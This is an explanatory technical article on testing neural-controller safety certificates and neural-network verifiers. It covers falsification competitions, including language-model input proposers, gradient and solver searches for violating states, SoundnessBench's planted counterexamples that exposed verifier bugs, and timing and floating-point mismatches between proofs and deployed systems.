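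Surrogate tools replace the simulator for most of the search. ARIsTEO fits a simple, fast model to the data, searches for violations in that model, and then tries them on the simulator. If a violation is spurious, ARIsTEO uses the simulator run to help correct the fast model. FReaK computes its surrogate's reachable set and solves an optimisation problem to find the trajectory in that set with the lowest robustness value. FalCAuN learns a finite-state machine and looks for a violation with a model checker, a program that explores all the machine's behaviours.

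ForeSee uses tree search to deal with the scale problem. A requirement's nested parts form a tree. ForeSee repeatedly walks down this tree to choose parts to falsify, then runs CMA-ES on those parts alone. It makes more attempts on branches that have led to low scores. In the example above, it can work on the speed without the engine's larger number masking it.

Reinforcement learning builds the input during the run. In CRLFal, a neural network takes the system's current output, chooses the next piece of input, and receives a reward based on how much the latest behaviour contributed to a violation. The other methods learn from a run only after it ends.

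The newest approach is to have a language model propose inputs. GLLMPro, which first entered the competition in 2026, gives OpenAI's GPT-5 the requirement, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the scores of earlier runs. GPT-5 generates up to eight candidate inputs, and GLLMPro discards duplicates and out-of-range inputs before simulating the rest.

### The 2026 competition

Each tool in the competition gets ten trials per requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per trial. The trials are repeated because most of the methods involve chance. Each entry in the table, which covers the fixed format, shows the number of successful trials out of ten, followed by the average number of simulations in those trials. A dash means Khandait and colleagues list no result.

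| Requirement | Random | ATheNA (annealing) | ARIsTEO (surrogate) | ForeSee (tree search) | Ψ-TaLiRo (Bayesian) | CRLFal (reinforcement learning) | GLLMPro (language model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car speed (AT1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 (473) | 5 (1,132) | 10 (31) | 10 (1) |
| Five cars in a line (CC5) | 10 (37) | 10 (92) | 10 (33) | 10 (52) | 10 (32) | 10 (4.5) | 7 (251) |
| Magnet (NN) | 10 (277) | 10 (53) | 10 (129) | 10 (127) | 10 (76) | – | 10 (158) |
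| Magnet, looser tolerance (NNβ) | – | 1 (305) | 4 (358) | 5 (809) | 0 | – | 10 (170) |
| Magnet, near-constant target (NNx) | 8 (457) | 10 (228) | 10 (142) | 0 | 10 (144) | – | – |
| Steam condenser (SC) | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |

On AT1, three of the methods failed in every trial, while GPT-5 succeeded on its first guess every time. But on CC5, GPT-5 failed in three trials, and random search needed only 37 simulations. The organisers declare no winner, and the tools didn't compete on equal terms. For example, Ψ-TaLiRo had to split its 1,500 simulations among all of a model's requirements, which must have hurt its results on AT1. CRLFal ran with a self-imposed limit of 100.

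The last four rows involve neural controllers. In the magnet benchmark, a network moves a levitating magnet to a target position that the falsifier can change. If the magnet is further from the target than 0.005 plus 3% of the target value, it must begin a full second inside that tolerance within two seconds. Every tool with a result found a violation of this requirement. Raising the 3% to 4% gives NNβ, where most tools' success rates fell sharply even though the controller and the plant were the same. Few of the controller's failures are large enough to exceed the looser limit.

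*ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) states that nobody ran random search on NNβ, NNx, the steam condenser or an aircraft benchmark in the free format, so the dashes under "Random" are not failures. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues list it with zero successes on all four. In the fixed format, random search was tried on a neural controller and found violations of NN in all ten trials and of NNx in eight. Its best-documented misses are on conventional systems, namely AT1 and a requirement on the gap between the last two of the five cars (CC4), where it failed in all ten trials in both formats. CRLFal violated CC4 in eight of ten trials, after about 44 simulations on average.

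The steam condenser is a better example of how falsifiers can miss a neural controller's violation. A recurrent network has to keep the pressure between 87 and 87.5 from 30 to 35 seconds, while the falsifier varies an input between 3.99 and 4.01. In 2025, FReaK found a violation in all ten trials, after 45 simulations on average. FReaK didn't enter in 2026, and the five tools with free-format results that year found no violation in ten trials each. Anyone who saw only the 2026 results might have concluded that the controller was fine. Since each team chose its own control points, it is unclear how much of FReaK's success came from its search and how much from the signals it searched over.

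### How language models guess

GPT-5's first-guess success on AT1 is easy to understand, because a car goes fast when the throttle is pressed and the brake is left alone. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used their tool, LLM-Falsifier, to test how much this kind of knowledge matters. The tool asks the model for one input at a time and shows it its ten most recent attempts. When the prompt gave only numbered inputs and scores, the small model GPT-5 nano needed an average of 25 simulations to violate AT1 and failed in one trial of ten. When the prompt also named the throttle, brake and speed and stated the requirement, the model needed an average of 1.4 simulations and never failed.

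The full prompt adds the output at several moments and the critical time, the moment that determined the robustness value. For the near miss described above, the critical time is 20 seconds, when the speed was 119.6. With this prompt and the larger GPT-5 mini, LLM-Falsifier beat the best 2025 competition tool on 12 of 21 requirements and tied with it on two, ranked by successful trials and then by number of simulations. On six requirements, it found a violation with its first simulation in every trial.

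Knowledge of physics can't explain all six, because on one of them, NNx, GPT-5 nano succeeded on its first guess even without names or the requirement. A language model probably starts with a tidy input, such as every control point at the middle or the end of its range, which random search almost never draws. Falsifiers of every kind could try such inputs first with almost no extra computation.

LLM-Falsifier did badly on the other neural-controller requirements. It found a violation of NN in one trial of ten, and no violations of NNβ or the steam condenser requirement. A name like "throttle" suggests how to make a car speed up, but the name of a magnet's target position doesn't suggest which sequence of targets will make the controller violate its requirement. The small budget may also have hurt, since Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues stopped each trial after 100 simulations to save money.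 GLLMPro, which was allowed up to 1,500, violated both magnet requirements in every fixed-format trial, but needed 158 and 170 simulations on average. Both tools used OpenAI models from 2025, so stronger current models may well do better.

A search that runs few simulations can still be slow. On the car model, each attempt with GPT-5 mini took about 82 seconds, which is worthwhile when a simulation takes an hour but not when it takes a second.

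### Re-checking a counterexample

Teams run their tools on their own computers, so the organisers ask for each violating input and run it again. Their validator checks that the input is within the allowed range, that the run violates the requirement, and that the reported robustness value agrees with the verdict. Some counterexamples fail this check, for reasons that also matter when someone uses a counterexample to refute a certificate.

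Rounding can cause a validator to reject a legitimate violation. In a fuel-control benchmark, the throttle angle must be strictly below 61.2 degrees. ARIsTEO and ATheNA found violations with angles just under this limit, but the file format kept too few digits and stored the angles as exactly 61.2. The validator then correctly rejected the stored inputs as forbidden.

Another reason is that a tool may evaluate the requirement differently. FalCAuN divides time into separate steps, which are 5 seconds long for the five cars. CC4 roughly requires that every 30 seconds include the start of a 5-second stretch in which the gap between the last two cars is at least 8. Suppose the gap is wide enough only from 12 to 18 seconds. The run contains the required stretch, but FalCAuN checks the gap at 10, 15 and 20 seconds and finds it wide enough only at 15, so it reports a violation that didn't happen.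 FalCAuN reported a violation of CC4 in all ten free-format trials, and the validator did not confirm them.

The validator can be wrong too. In 2025 it rejected several counterexamples for the magnet controller that the organisers inspected by hand and found correct. The validator's developer had left the competition, and nobody had time to find the cause. In the 2026 results, ARIsTEO's and ATheNA's magnet counterexamples are again unconfirmed, and the organisers still plan to check the validator for bugs.

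Falsifiers make such disputes more likely by stopping at the first negative score. A violation by 0.2 out of 120 can vanish with a different version of the simulator or a slightly different interpolation of the input. Continuing the search until the violation is large and storing the input at full precision would prevent many of these disputes. If a small violation matters, an engineer can recompute the run using sets guaranteed to contain the model's exact trajectory.

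### Climbing towards a bad state

A search for a state that violates a certificate condition can use gradients, which most trajectory searches lack. The certificate and the controller are both neural networks, so backpropagation, which computes how a network's output changes with its weights during training, can also compute how the output changes with the state. A gradient attack starts at some state and repeatedly moves in the direction that worsens the condition fastest.

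A verifier might accept the false barrier function B = θ² + 4ω² − 4 for the simplified pendulum under the strict condition that B never rises anywhere. B changes at the rate −6θω − 8ω². At θ = 1 and ω = 0.5, the rate is −5, so the condition holds. The slope of the rate there is −6ω = −3 in θ and −6θ − 16ω = −14 in ω. Adding 0.05 times the slope to the point gives θ = 0.85 and ω = −0.2. The rate at this new point is +0.70, so B rises there, which refutes the certificate after one step.

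If the condition applies only where B = 0, the attack must also stay on that border, for instance by moving back to it after each step. If there is a disturbance, the attack must also adjust its values while keeping them within their bounds.

The attack can get stuck at a state where every small move leads further from a violation, even though a violation exists elsewhere. Programs therefore restart it from many different states. Even if every attempt fails, this doesn't prove that the condition holds everywhere. When an attempt does find a violation, the program can confirm it by evaluating the condition at that one state.

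### Solving for a bad state

A constraint solver can search the whole region. Chang and colleagues used the solver dReal in their 2019 training loop to check whether any state outside the tiny excluded ball violates a Lyapunov condition.

dReal can't decide such questions exactly, so it works with an error tolerance δ. It gives one of two answers. "Unsatisfiable" means that no counterexample exists. The other answer, "δ-satisfiable", comes with a state, but that state is only certain to be a counterexample in a slightly relaxed sense. If δ is 0.001, the solver may return a state where dV/dt is −0.0005. V is falling there, as it should, so the counterexample is spurious.

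Chang and colleagues limit spurious counterexamples by choosing δ much smaller than ε, which sets the size of the excluded ball. Suppose V falls at a rate equal to the squared distance from the target. Excluding the ball removes all states where the squared distance is below ε, so V falls at a rate of at least ε everywhere else. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the solver can't wrongly report any of the remaining states as a violation.

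Spurious counterexamples do no harm in training, because they only add sample states at which the condition already holds. Someone trying to refute a finished certificate, however, must evaluate the condition again at the state the solver returned. dReal is reliable when it reports that no violation exists, but a violation it reports may be spurious, which suits verification but not falsification.

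### An exact test for ReLU barrier functions

Chang and colleagues used smooth networks because their conditions need a slope at every state. Many barrier functions use ReLU units, which have kinks where the slope jumps. Some verifiers assign a slope at the kink by convention. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* that the theorem behind the slope condition doesn't cover functions with kinks, and they give an exact condition that does.

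They call the barrier function h and use the opposite sign to the pendulum's, so h ≥ 0 is the safe side. On each linear piece, h has a constant slope w, and f(x) is the velocity that the system gives the state x. No trajectory can leave the safe side if and only if

w · f(x) ≥ 0

at every border state x of every piece that the border properly crosses or runs along, as opposed to touching it only at a corner. In other words, h must not be falling at the border. A state on a kink belongs to several pieces and has to pass the test for each of them.

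The simplified pendulum, with dθ/dt = ω and dω/dt = −θ − ω, shows why. Let h = 1 − |θ| − |ω|, which a small ReLU network can represent exactly. The safe side of h is a diamond with a corner at θ = 1, ω = 0, where the velocity f is (0, −1). On the piece above the corner, the slope w of h is (−1, −1) and w · f is +1, so the test passes, but on the piece below, w is (−1, 1) and w · f is −1, so it fails. A verifier that used the upper piece's slope would pass the corner, even though the pendulum moves straight down from there and out of the diamond.

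The test is exact because a failure at a kink implies violations nearby. If the velocity points outwards for one piece at a kink, it also points outwards at nearby border states inside that piece, since velocities change gradually. At those states h has an ordinary slope, so trajectories do cross the border. Ren and colleagues check each piece once, whereas an earlier exact method had to check every combination of the pieces that meet, or 2ⁿ − 1 combinations for n pieces. The earlier condition also contained strict inequalities that optimisation programs can't handle, and relaxing them meant that a failed test no longer proved a violation.

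The algorithm first finds one border piece by taking a safe point and an unsafe point and repeatedly halving the segment between them. It then moves to neighbouring pieces along the border until it finds no new ones, which reaches every piece if the border is connected. On each piece, an optimiser minimises w · f. Any negative value refutes the certificate, even if it isn't the lowest. If the optimiser finds no negative value, dReal tries to prove that none exists. Linear systems don't need this last step, because the optimiser's answer is exact.

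Ren and colleagues tried this on 24 trained barrier functions for four systems with two to six state variables and no separate controller or disturbance. They verified 17 and refuted 7. The earlier method could verify only five, all for the two-dimensional system, and otherwise returned "unknown" or ran out of memory. Each check took from 4 seconds to more than eight and a half hours. The slowest was a refutation for the six-dimensional system, and listing the 7,728 border pieces took all but 13 seconds of it. A falsifier could instead test each piece as soon as it is found and stop at the first violation, so it might finish much earlier.

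All four systems are plainly safe. In the six-dimensional one, for instance, every variable shrinks towards zero, the runs start within 0.2 of the origin, and the unsafe set is more than 6 away. Two of the four barrier functions for that system were still false, and a search for an unsafe trajectory could not have exposed either of them because no such trajectory exists.

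## Which verifier bugs have concrete counterexamples revealed?

If a verifier reports that a network's output h(x) is positive for every input x in a box, a single input in the box with a clearly negative h(x) proves the verdict false, as with the pendulum's false barrier function. Checking an input takes one run of the network and doesn't require the verifier's code, so it works on closed-source tools, but it doesn't show where the bug is.

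Counterexamples that expose a verifier bug are hard to find because many verifiers begin with a gradient attack. If the attack succeeds, the tool returns "falsified" without running its proof code. A false "verified" therefore tends to occur where an attack has already failed, and the same attack will probably fail again.

### A perfect score in 2023

VNN-COMP is a yearly competition for neural network verifiers, separate from the one that supplied the pendulum. In one of its 2023 benchmarks, verifiers had to determine whether two image classifiers, both small vision transformers, give the same answer when every pixel changes by up to 1/255. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the α,β-CROWN team dropped every image for which an attack with 1,000 restarts of 100 steps found a counterexample,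 and every image that a basic method could verify. It kept 100 of the remaining images for each classifier.

Marabou, a rival verifier, reported "verified" on the whole benchmark, and no entrant could falsify any of it. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) note in *SoundnessBench* that Marabou's result was later found to be unsound because of problems in how it used an external solver. Many of the verdicts may still be correct, but Marabou hadn't proved them.

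In hindsight, the score was suspiciously good, since two years later the best tool on this benchmark verified only 125 of the 200 instances. But in 2023 it could have been a real advance. The other entrants' results couldn't show whether it was, because the α,β-CROWN team had filtered out the images most likely to expose a false verdict.

### Planting a counterexample and hiding it

Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench to get around this problem. They train networks to be wrong at inputs chosen in advance and make those inputs very hard for an attack to find. A verifier that returns "verified" on such a network is wrong, even if no other tool can find the error.

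Each test instance starts from a random input of 10, 25 or 75 numbers with a random label, 0 or 1. The claim to verify is that the network gives this label to every input whose coordinates all lie within ε of the original, where ε is 0.2 or 0.5. For ten instances per network, the researchers pick another point in this box of allowed inputs and train the network to give the wrong label there. They shift every coordinate by at least 98% of ε, which puts the planted point near a corner of the box. Another ten instances have no planted counterexample, so developers can't assume the right answer is always "falsified".

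Training must make the network wrong at the planted points but right everywhere else an attack might search. An ordinary training loss would keep increasing the network's confidence in the wrong label, which makes the planted point easier to find. Zhou and colleagues therefore use a loss that stops increasing this confidence once the wrong label leads by 0.01. To make the network right elsewhere, they attack it in every training round and train it to give the correct label at the inputs the attack finds. Training on the newest attack alone undoes what the network learned from earlier ones, so they train on the attack inputs from the last 300 rounds.

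Both measures were needed in the tests on small convolutional networks. Without the limit of 0.01, an average of at most 1.2 of the ten planted counterexamples stayed hidden, compared with 5.8 to 10 with it, depending on the setting. Training on only the newest attack left none hidden.

After training, the researchers attacked every network much harder, with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and with AutoAttack, a package that combines several attack methods. They discarded every instance in which any attack succeeded, which left 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples in 26 networks. The attacks found no counterexamples in the 260 instances without a planted one.

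The surviving counterexamples occupy tiny regions. In one of the networks with 25 inputs and ε = 0.5, moving a planted point by an average of 0.00026 per coordinate restored the correct label. If the region were a cube of that size, a random input from the box would land in it about once in 10⁸² tries. Gradients don't help much either, since training has removed most of the slopes that would lead an attack to these regions.

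### The false verdicts

Zhou and colleagues gave four verifiers 100 seconds per instance. They ran α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, in two modes each. One mode splits the input box, as described earlier, and the other splits cases by whether a unit inside the network is active. They also tested PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, and the versions of Marabou from the 2023 and 2024 competitions. The table gives the number of false "verified" verdicts. A dash means the tool doesn't support the network.

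| Network | Hidden counterexamples | α,β-CROWN (unit / input splitting) | NeuralSAT (unit / input splitting) | PyRAT | Marabou 2023 | Marabou 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, 75 inputs, ε = 0.2 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average pooling, 25 inputs, ε = 0.5 | 9 | 9 / 6 | 9 / 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tanh units, 75 inputs, ε = 0.2 | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Vision transformer, 25 inputs, ε = 0.2 | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | – | 9 | – |
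| Vision transformer, 75 inputs, ε = 0.2 | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | – | 10 | – |
| The other 21 networks | 166 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because they share a library, auto_LiRPA, which computes the bounds. The bug was in its treatment of average-pooling layers. Such a layer slides a window along its input and outputs the average at each position. auto_LiRPA assumed that the window always moves by its own width. When a network used a different step, the library computed wrong bounds without giving any warning.

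This can lead to a false proof even with a row of just five numbers, x₁ to x₅. Suppose the window is three numbers wide and moves by two. The layer outputs A, the average of x₁, x₂ and x₃, and B, the average of x₃, x₄ and x₅. Let x₃ be anything from −1 to 1 and the other numbers be 0, and let the claim be that h = 0.5 + A + B is always positive. A and B both equal x₃/3, so at x₃ = −1 the value of h is 0.5 − 2/3, or about −0.17, and the claim is false. A verifier that assumes a step of three starts the second window at x₄, so it leaves x₃ out of B. It calculates a minimum of 0.5 − 1/3, or about 0.17, and accepts the claim.

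The auto_LiRPA developers fixed the bug using these test cases, and both verifiers adopted the fix. Three of the SoundnessBench authors had also written auto_LiRPA, so the bug was in their own software. Two verifiers that share code can easily agree on a wrong verdict, and comparing their verdicts in a competition won't reveal the error.

The Marabou errors remain unexplained, though the tool's developers suspect its connection to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program that Marabou uses for part of the work. This may be the same fault that invalidated the 2023 competition result, but nobody has confirmed that. The 2024 version gave no false verdicts, but it doesn't accept vision transformers, so the benchmark can't be used to check whether the transformer errors are gone.

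Without the planted counterexamples, a benchmark that counted verified instances would have ranked the faulty tools first. On the average-pooling instances with nothing planted, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT verified 70% to 75%, while PyRAT and both versions of Marabou verified none. On the vision transformer instances with nothing planted, Marabou 2023 verified all of them, while α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT verified none. Zhou and colleagues mark these results as probably unsound.

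### Looking for the error inside the network

A test can also check a verifier's intermediate bounds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists a verifier called ACT, from the University of New South Wales, that does this. To detect unsound code, ACT runs the network on sampled inputs and checks that the intermediate values stay within the bounds it has computed. A single value outside its bounds reveals an error, even if the final output is fine.

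In the five-number example, this makes the bug far easier to find. The faulty verifier calculates that B is always 0, but any x₃ other than 0 gives a different B, so almost any random input exposes the mistake. The output exposes it only when x₃ is −0.75 or lower, an eighth of its range. The difference can be much larger in a real network, because the output may be wrong only in a pocket like those in SoundnessBench. However, the tester needs the verifier's intermediate bounds, which a closed-source tool may not provide. The method also can't catch a bug that loses part of the search but computes every bound correctly.

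### How large a bug can pass the test?

Zhou and colleagues also deliberately put bugs into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and ran them on four of the convolutional networks. In one experiment, they had to shrink the input box and the bounds inside the network by 26% to 50%, depending on the network, before the verifier accepted a false claim. In another, they made the verifier randomly discard some of the boxes it created by splitting. It accepted its first false claim when it was discarding between 38% and 45% of them.

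Zhou and colleagues present these results as evidence that SoundnessBench works. But the results also imply that a verifier could ignore a third of its boxes, which would make its proofs worthless, and still pass on all four networks. This is probably because the instances are hard. A slightly broken verifier usually times out before it can accept anything, and SoundnessBench doesn't count a timeout as an error. PyRAT's clean record is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, since PyRAT verified few of the instances without planted counterexamples and none on the average-pooling networks.

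All 26 networks are small classifiers trained on random data, not controllers, so the share of false verdicts can't be used to estimate how often a tool wrongly certifies a controller. The pooling bug is irrelevant to a network that reads an angle and a speed, though it could affect one that reads camera images. SoundnessBench also doesn't test some operations that certificates need, such as the sine in the pendulum's equations.

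The shared code is a more direct link to controllers, because α,β-CROWN, which Li and colleagues use to certify them, relies on auto_LiRPA for its bounds. If auto_LiRPA had a similar mistake in an operation that controllers or their plant models use, α,β-CROWN could accept a false Lyapunov function.

### Penalties for wrong verdicts

VNN-COMP gives a tool 10 points for a correct verdict and deducts 150 for a wrong one, so guessing "verified" raises a tool's expected score only if the guess is right more than 15 times in 16. When tools disagree, the tool reporting a violation must supply a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it. The penalty therefore deters false verdicts only where some entrant can find a counterexample.

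In 2025, some counterexamples violated the claim on the computer that had found them but not on the organisers' computer, because of rounding. The organisers therefore scored the main part of the competition twice. They first required a strict violation, then allowed an error of one millionth. The number of penalties changed a lot:

| Tool | Penalties, strict | Penalties, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|
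| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

Under strict scoring, tools sometimes got credit for contradictory verdicts. On one benchmark of 200 colour images, NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, got credit for verifying 190 instances and α,β-CROWN for falsifying 29, so at least 19 instances must have been credited as both verified and falsified. With the tolerance, NNV received 19 penalties and fell from first place on the benchmark to a score of zero. The α,β-CROWN team had kept some images with known counterexamples in this benchmark to catch unsound tools. NNV includes a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which might explain the errors, although Kaulen and colleagues don't give a cause.

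SobolBox had the most penalties, and its developer warns that its "verified" verdicts are unsound. The tool samples inputs, runs an optimiser from the most promising ones, and reports "verified" if the most extreme outputs it finds don't violate the claim, even though the search may have missed a counterexample. On a benchmark of 1,080 claims about sentence classifiers, 795 of SobolBox's "verified" verdicts counted as correct under strict scoring. With the tolerance, only 413 did, and SobolBox had 403 penalties.

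The 2025 competition also included a version of SoundnessBench with 50 instances. α,β-CROWN, whose team had contributed the benchmark, found a counterexample in all 50. NeuralSAT found counterexamples in 30 but reported "verified" on 12 others, and CORA reported "verified" on 18. All of these "verified" verdicts earned points under strict scoring but incurred penalties when the tolerance was applied, which cut NeuralSAT's total for the benchmark from 420 points to −1,500.

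The submitted counterexamples to these verdicts must have been extremely close to the boundary between valid and invalid, since a tolerance of one millionth decided whether they counted. On their own, they don't prove that NeuralSAT and CORA were wrong, but the verdicts were probably false because the benchmark's description states that every instance has a counterexample. Entrants could also learn the right answer from that description. The original SoundnessBench avoids this problem by including instances with no planted counterexample, and the 2026 description says only that some instances contain a hidden one.

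Ladner and colleagues changed the rules again for 2026. The input must now lie exactly within the permitted region, because a tolerance there could turn a true claim into a false one. The organisers run every counterexample with a fixed version of the software. If the output violates the claim exactly, they can use the counterexample to penalise other tools. If it misses by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted it still gets its points, but no other tool is penalised. This protects correct verifiers from borderline counterexamples, but it also lets some false "verified" verdicts through.

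The 2026 penalty counts are a poor measure of unsoundness because they include reported violations without a valid counterexample. Agate, a new tool, received 955 penalties. Its developer traced many of them to a last-minute bug that corrupted the counterexamples it wrote out, so the violations it reported in those cases may have been real. α,β-CROWN, the winner, received one penalty. Vibecheck, which came second, received none in more than 3,100 solved instances. Its team wrote it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Verifiers will probably appear faster as AI writes more of them, which makes tests with known answers more important.

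One such test, SAT ReLU, consists of networks translated from random logical formulas, half of which can be satisfied. An input violates the claim only if it encodes values that satisfy the formula, so the correct verdict is known before any verifier runs. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA gave the correct verdict on all 100 networks, while SobolBox found 10 of the 50 violations and received 33 penalties.

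### Certificates for controllers

Two VNN-COMP benchmarks test certificates for control systems directly. One, cersyve, combines a neural safety certificate, the controller and the plant's equations into a single network. The verifier must decide whether the certificate conditions hold at every state in a bounded region. α,β-CROWN solved all 12 instances in 2025, proving six certificates and refuting the other six. The benchmark has an early and a fine-tuned version of each certificate, so the false ones are probably the early versions.

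In 2025, CORA got 11 of the 12 right and received a penalty on the last one. It had received credit for all six true certificates, so the penalty must have been for a false one. It is unclear from the published scores whether CORA accepted the false certificate or rejected it without a valid counterexample. The penalty reduced its score from 110 to −40. In 2026, CORA had no penalty on this benchmark, but nnenum, a verifier from Stony Brook University, had one that was ambiguous in the same way. Agate had six penalties and received no credit for any of the six violations, so its corrupted counterexamples are the likely cause.

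The false certificates in cersyve are easy to refute. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs a gradient attack and then one simple proof method, refuted all six in 2026. A verifier that starts with an attack will reject them before it reaches its proof code, so they are a weak test of soundness.

The other benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, concerns the stability of a drone that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. A small ReLU network replaces the drone's equations of motion, so the verifier doesn't have to handle sines and cosines. In each of the 80 instances, the verifier checks whether the Lyapunov conditions hold on a ring of states where V lies between two randomly chosen values. In 2025, α,β-CROWN verified 68 rings, found violations in the other 12, and received no penalty. It was the only tool with a result, so no other verifier confirmed the 68 proofs. Its team had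 also designed the benchmark and trained the certificate.

Well-known verifiers, including one that engineers use to certify regions for neural controllers, have accepted false claims about other networks. None of the errors described here refuted a published certified region for a neural controller.

### Knowing where to look

An ordinary attack can find many of the counterexamples that NNV overlooked, and the α,β-CROWN team had kept them in the benchmark to catch such errors. But attacks with 1,000 restarts searched the same boxes and missed the counterexamples that revealed the pooling bug and the Marabou errors. Those false verdicts were discovered only because Zhou and colleagues had chosen the counterexamples themselves.

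Before trusting a verifier with a controller, engineers can test it on a problem with a known counterexample. They could train a Lyapunov function that rises slightly at one chosen state, use attacks during training to make it fall everywhere else, and see whether the verifier wrongly accepts it. The test would be most useful if the network and plant model contained the same operations as the real ones, since auto_LiRPA's mistake showed up only in networks with a particular kind of pooling layer.

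## Can a run reveal that the certificate was proved for a different system?

Even a verifier with no bugs can certify a controller that later fails, if the machine's timing, arithmetic or physics differs from the equations in the proof. A run can reveal this mismatch, sometimes within a tenth of a second.

### Continuous feedback and sample-and-hold

Suppose a plant has one state variable, dx/dt = u, and a controller u = −25x that pushes x back towards zero. If the controller acts continuously, the Lyapunov function V = x² changes at the rate 2x · (−25x) = −50x². This is negative everywhere except at zero, so the certificate is valid.

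Now suppose the controller reads x every 0.1 seconds and holds its output in between. From x = 1 it outputs −25 for 0.1 seconds, which moves x by −2.5, to −1.5. The next output is +37.5, which moves x to 2.25. Each period multiplies x by −1.5, so after one second x is about 58 and V has grown from 1 to more than 3,300. This one run shows that the certificate doesn't carry over to the sampled controller that was built, though it remains true of the continuous-time system it was proved for.

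With a period of T seconds, the factor is 1 − 25T, so x still settles as long as T is below 0.08. x reaches zero after 0.04 seconds, so it overshoots if the period is any longer. At T = 0.05, for example, x goes from 1 to −0.25, and V rises from 0 to 0.0625 in the last hundredth of a second. In a log with one entry per period, V falls every time. The continuous-time condition is false for this system, but the system is stable and V is a valid discrete-time certificate for it.

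A replay program can miss even the diverging run if it takes each logged state, computes the controller's output there, and works out dV/dt from the plant equation. At x = −1.5 it gets u = 37.5 and a rate of −112.5, so V seems to be falling. It will get a negative rate at every other state too, because the calculation reproduces the closed loop that the verifier analyzed. But just before the reading at x = −1.5, the controller was still holding −25, and the true rate was +75. The program has to use the command that was actually applied, or compare V at successive states.

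In general, replay exposes a mismatch only if it runs on something closer to the deployed system than the verifier's model is, in the respect in which the model is wrong. A simulator with the correct hold will catch the timing error above, but not a wrong value for the pendulum's mass.

### One pendulum, two verdicts

The 2026 competition has a case of this timing difference in the opposite direction. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified the single pendulum with its 0.05-second hold, while immrax, which assumes continuous feedback, reported the same benchmark as falsified. Sasaki and colleagues show a simulation from the upper corner of the starting rectangle (θ = 1.175, ω = 0.2) in which the angle is still above 1 radian after half a second.

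Both verdicts can be correct because they concern different closed loops. The benchmark specifies the hold, so immrax's run is not a counterexample to it, and would not become one if recomputed with guaranteed sets. The hold seems to help here. The pendulum spends most of that half second swinging back towards upright, so each held torque is computed from a slightly earlier state with a larger angle, and is probably a little stronger than a continuously updated torque would be.

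A violation on a less faithful model therefore does not refute any claim about the deployed system, but it is still useful. If a timing difference of at most 0.05 seconds changes the verdict, the pendulum meets its requirement by only a small margin, and an engineer should check what happens when readings arrive late or unevenly. The difference in timing did not matter on four other instances, where immrax agreed with the other tools. Two of these involve a cart with a rotating weight, whose controllers hold their output for half a second.

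*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) had already traced disagreements on the pendulum and Attitude Control benchmarks to the same cause, when immrax first took part. The 2026 Attitude Control entry can't add evidence, because immrax's verdict is "falsified" in the results table but "verified" in the text.

Tools also simplify what happens outside the controller. In the aircraft-collision benchmark, a network issues advice each second, and the pilot may then choose among several accelerations. The requirement covers every choice. Some tools can't handle that many possibilities, so the organisers let them assume that the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, or always the worst one. For a starting climb rate of −22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach verified the system with the middle choice and falsified it with the worst. The proof therefore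 holds only for a pilot who always picks the middle acceleration. Replays that make the same assumption would agree with the proof, however many were run, even though a single run with the worst choice can show that the system violates the requirement.

JuliaReach made a subtler simplification in the car benchmark with the unknown acceleration error by treating the error as constant during a run, although the benchmark specifies only a bound. A falsifier would have to vary the error over time to test the cases that proof leaves out.

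### Real numbers and floating point

Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, but the deployed network usually runs in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after every operation. In 32-bit arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. The answer is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, or in 32-bit if the computer does the subtraction first, so the result depends on both the precision and the order of operations. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) calls the difference between the verified network and the running one the implementation gap.

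Rounding can break a property that holds in exact arithmetic. SoftSign, a function used inside some networks, is x/(|x| + 1), and over the real numbers it never falls as x grows. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives two 32-bit inputs where the larger input produces the smaller output. At x = 15 the output is 0.9375. At x = 15.0000029 the denominator should be 16.0000029, but the computer rounds it up to 16.0000038, and the output drops to 0.93749994.

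A drop of that size won't topple a pendulum, but it can refute a claim that holds with almost no margin. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, systematically produced such cases for image classifiers. They dimmed an image until the verifier MIPVerify only just accepted that no small change to the pixels would alter the network's answer. Then they took the permitted change that came closest to altering the answer and added tiny random noise until rounding error altered it.

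Jia and Rinard searched for counterexamples to claims that MIPVerify had accepted, using 32 images from each of two data sets and five implementations of the same network layers. They found one in 82 of the 320 cases. Winograd, a fast method with larger rounding errors, failed in 32 of its 64 cases, while plain matrix multiplication on the same graphics processor failed in 8. A counterexample for one implementation may not work on another, so they had to search each one separately.

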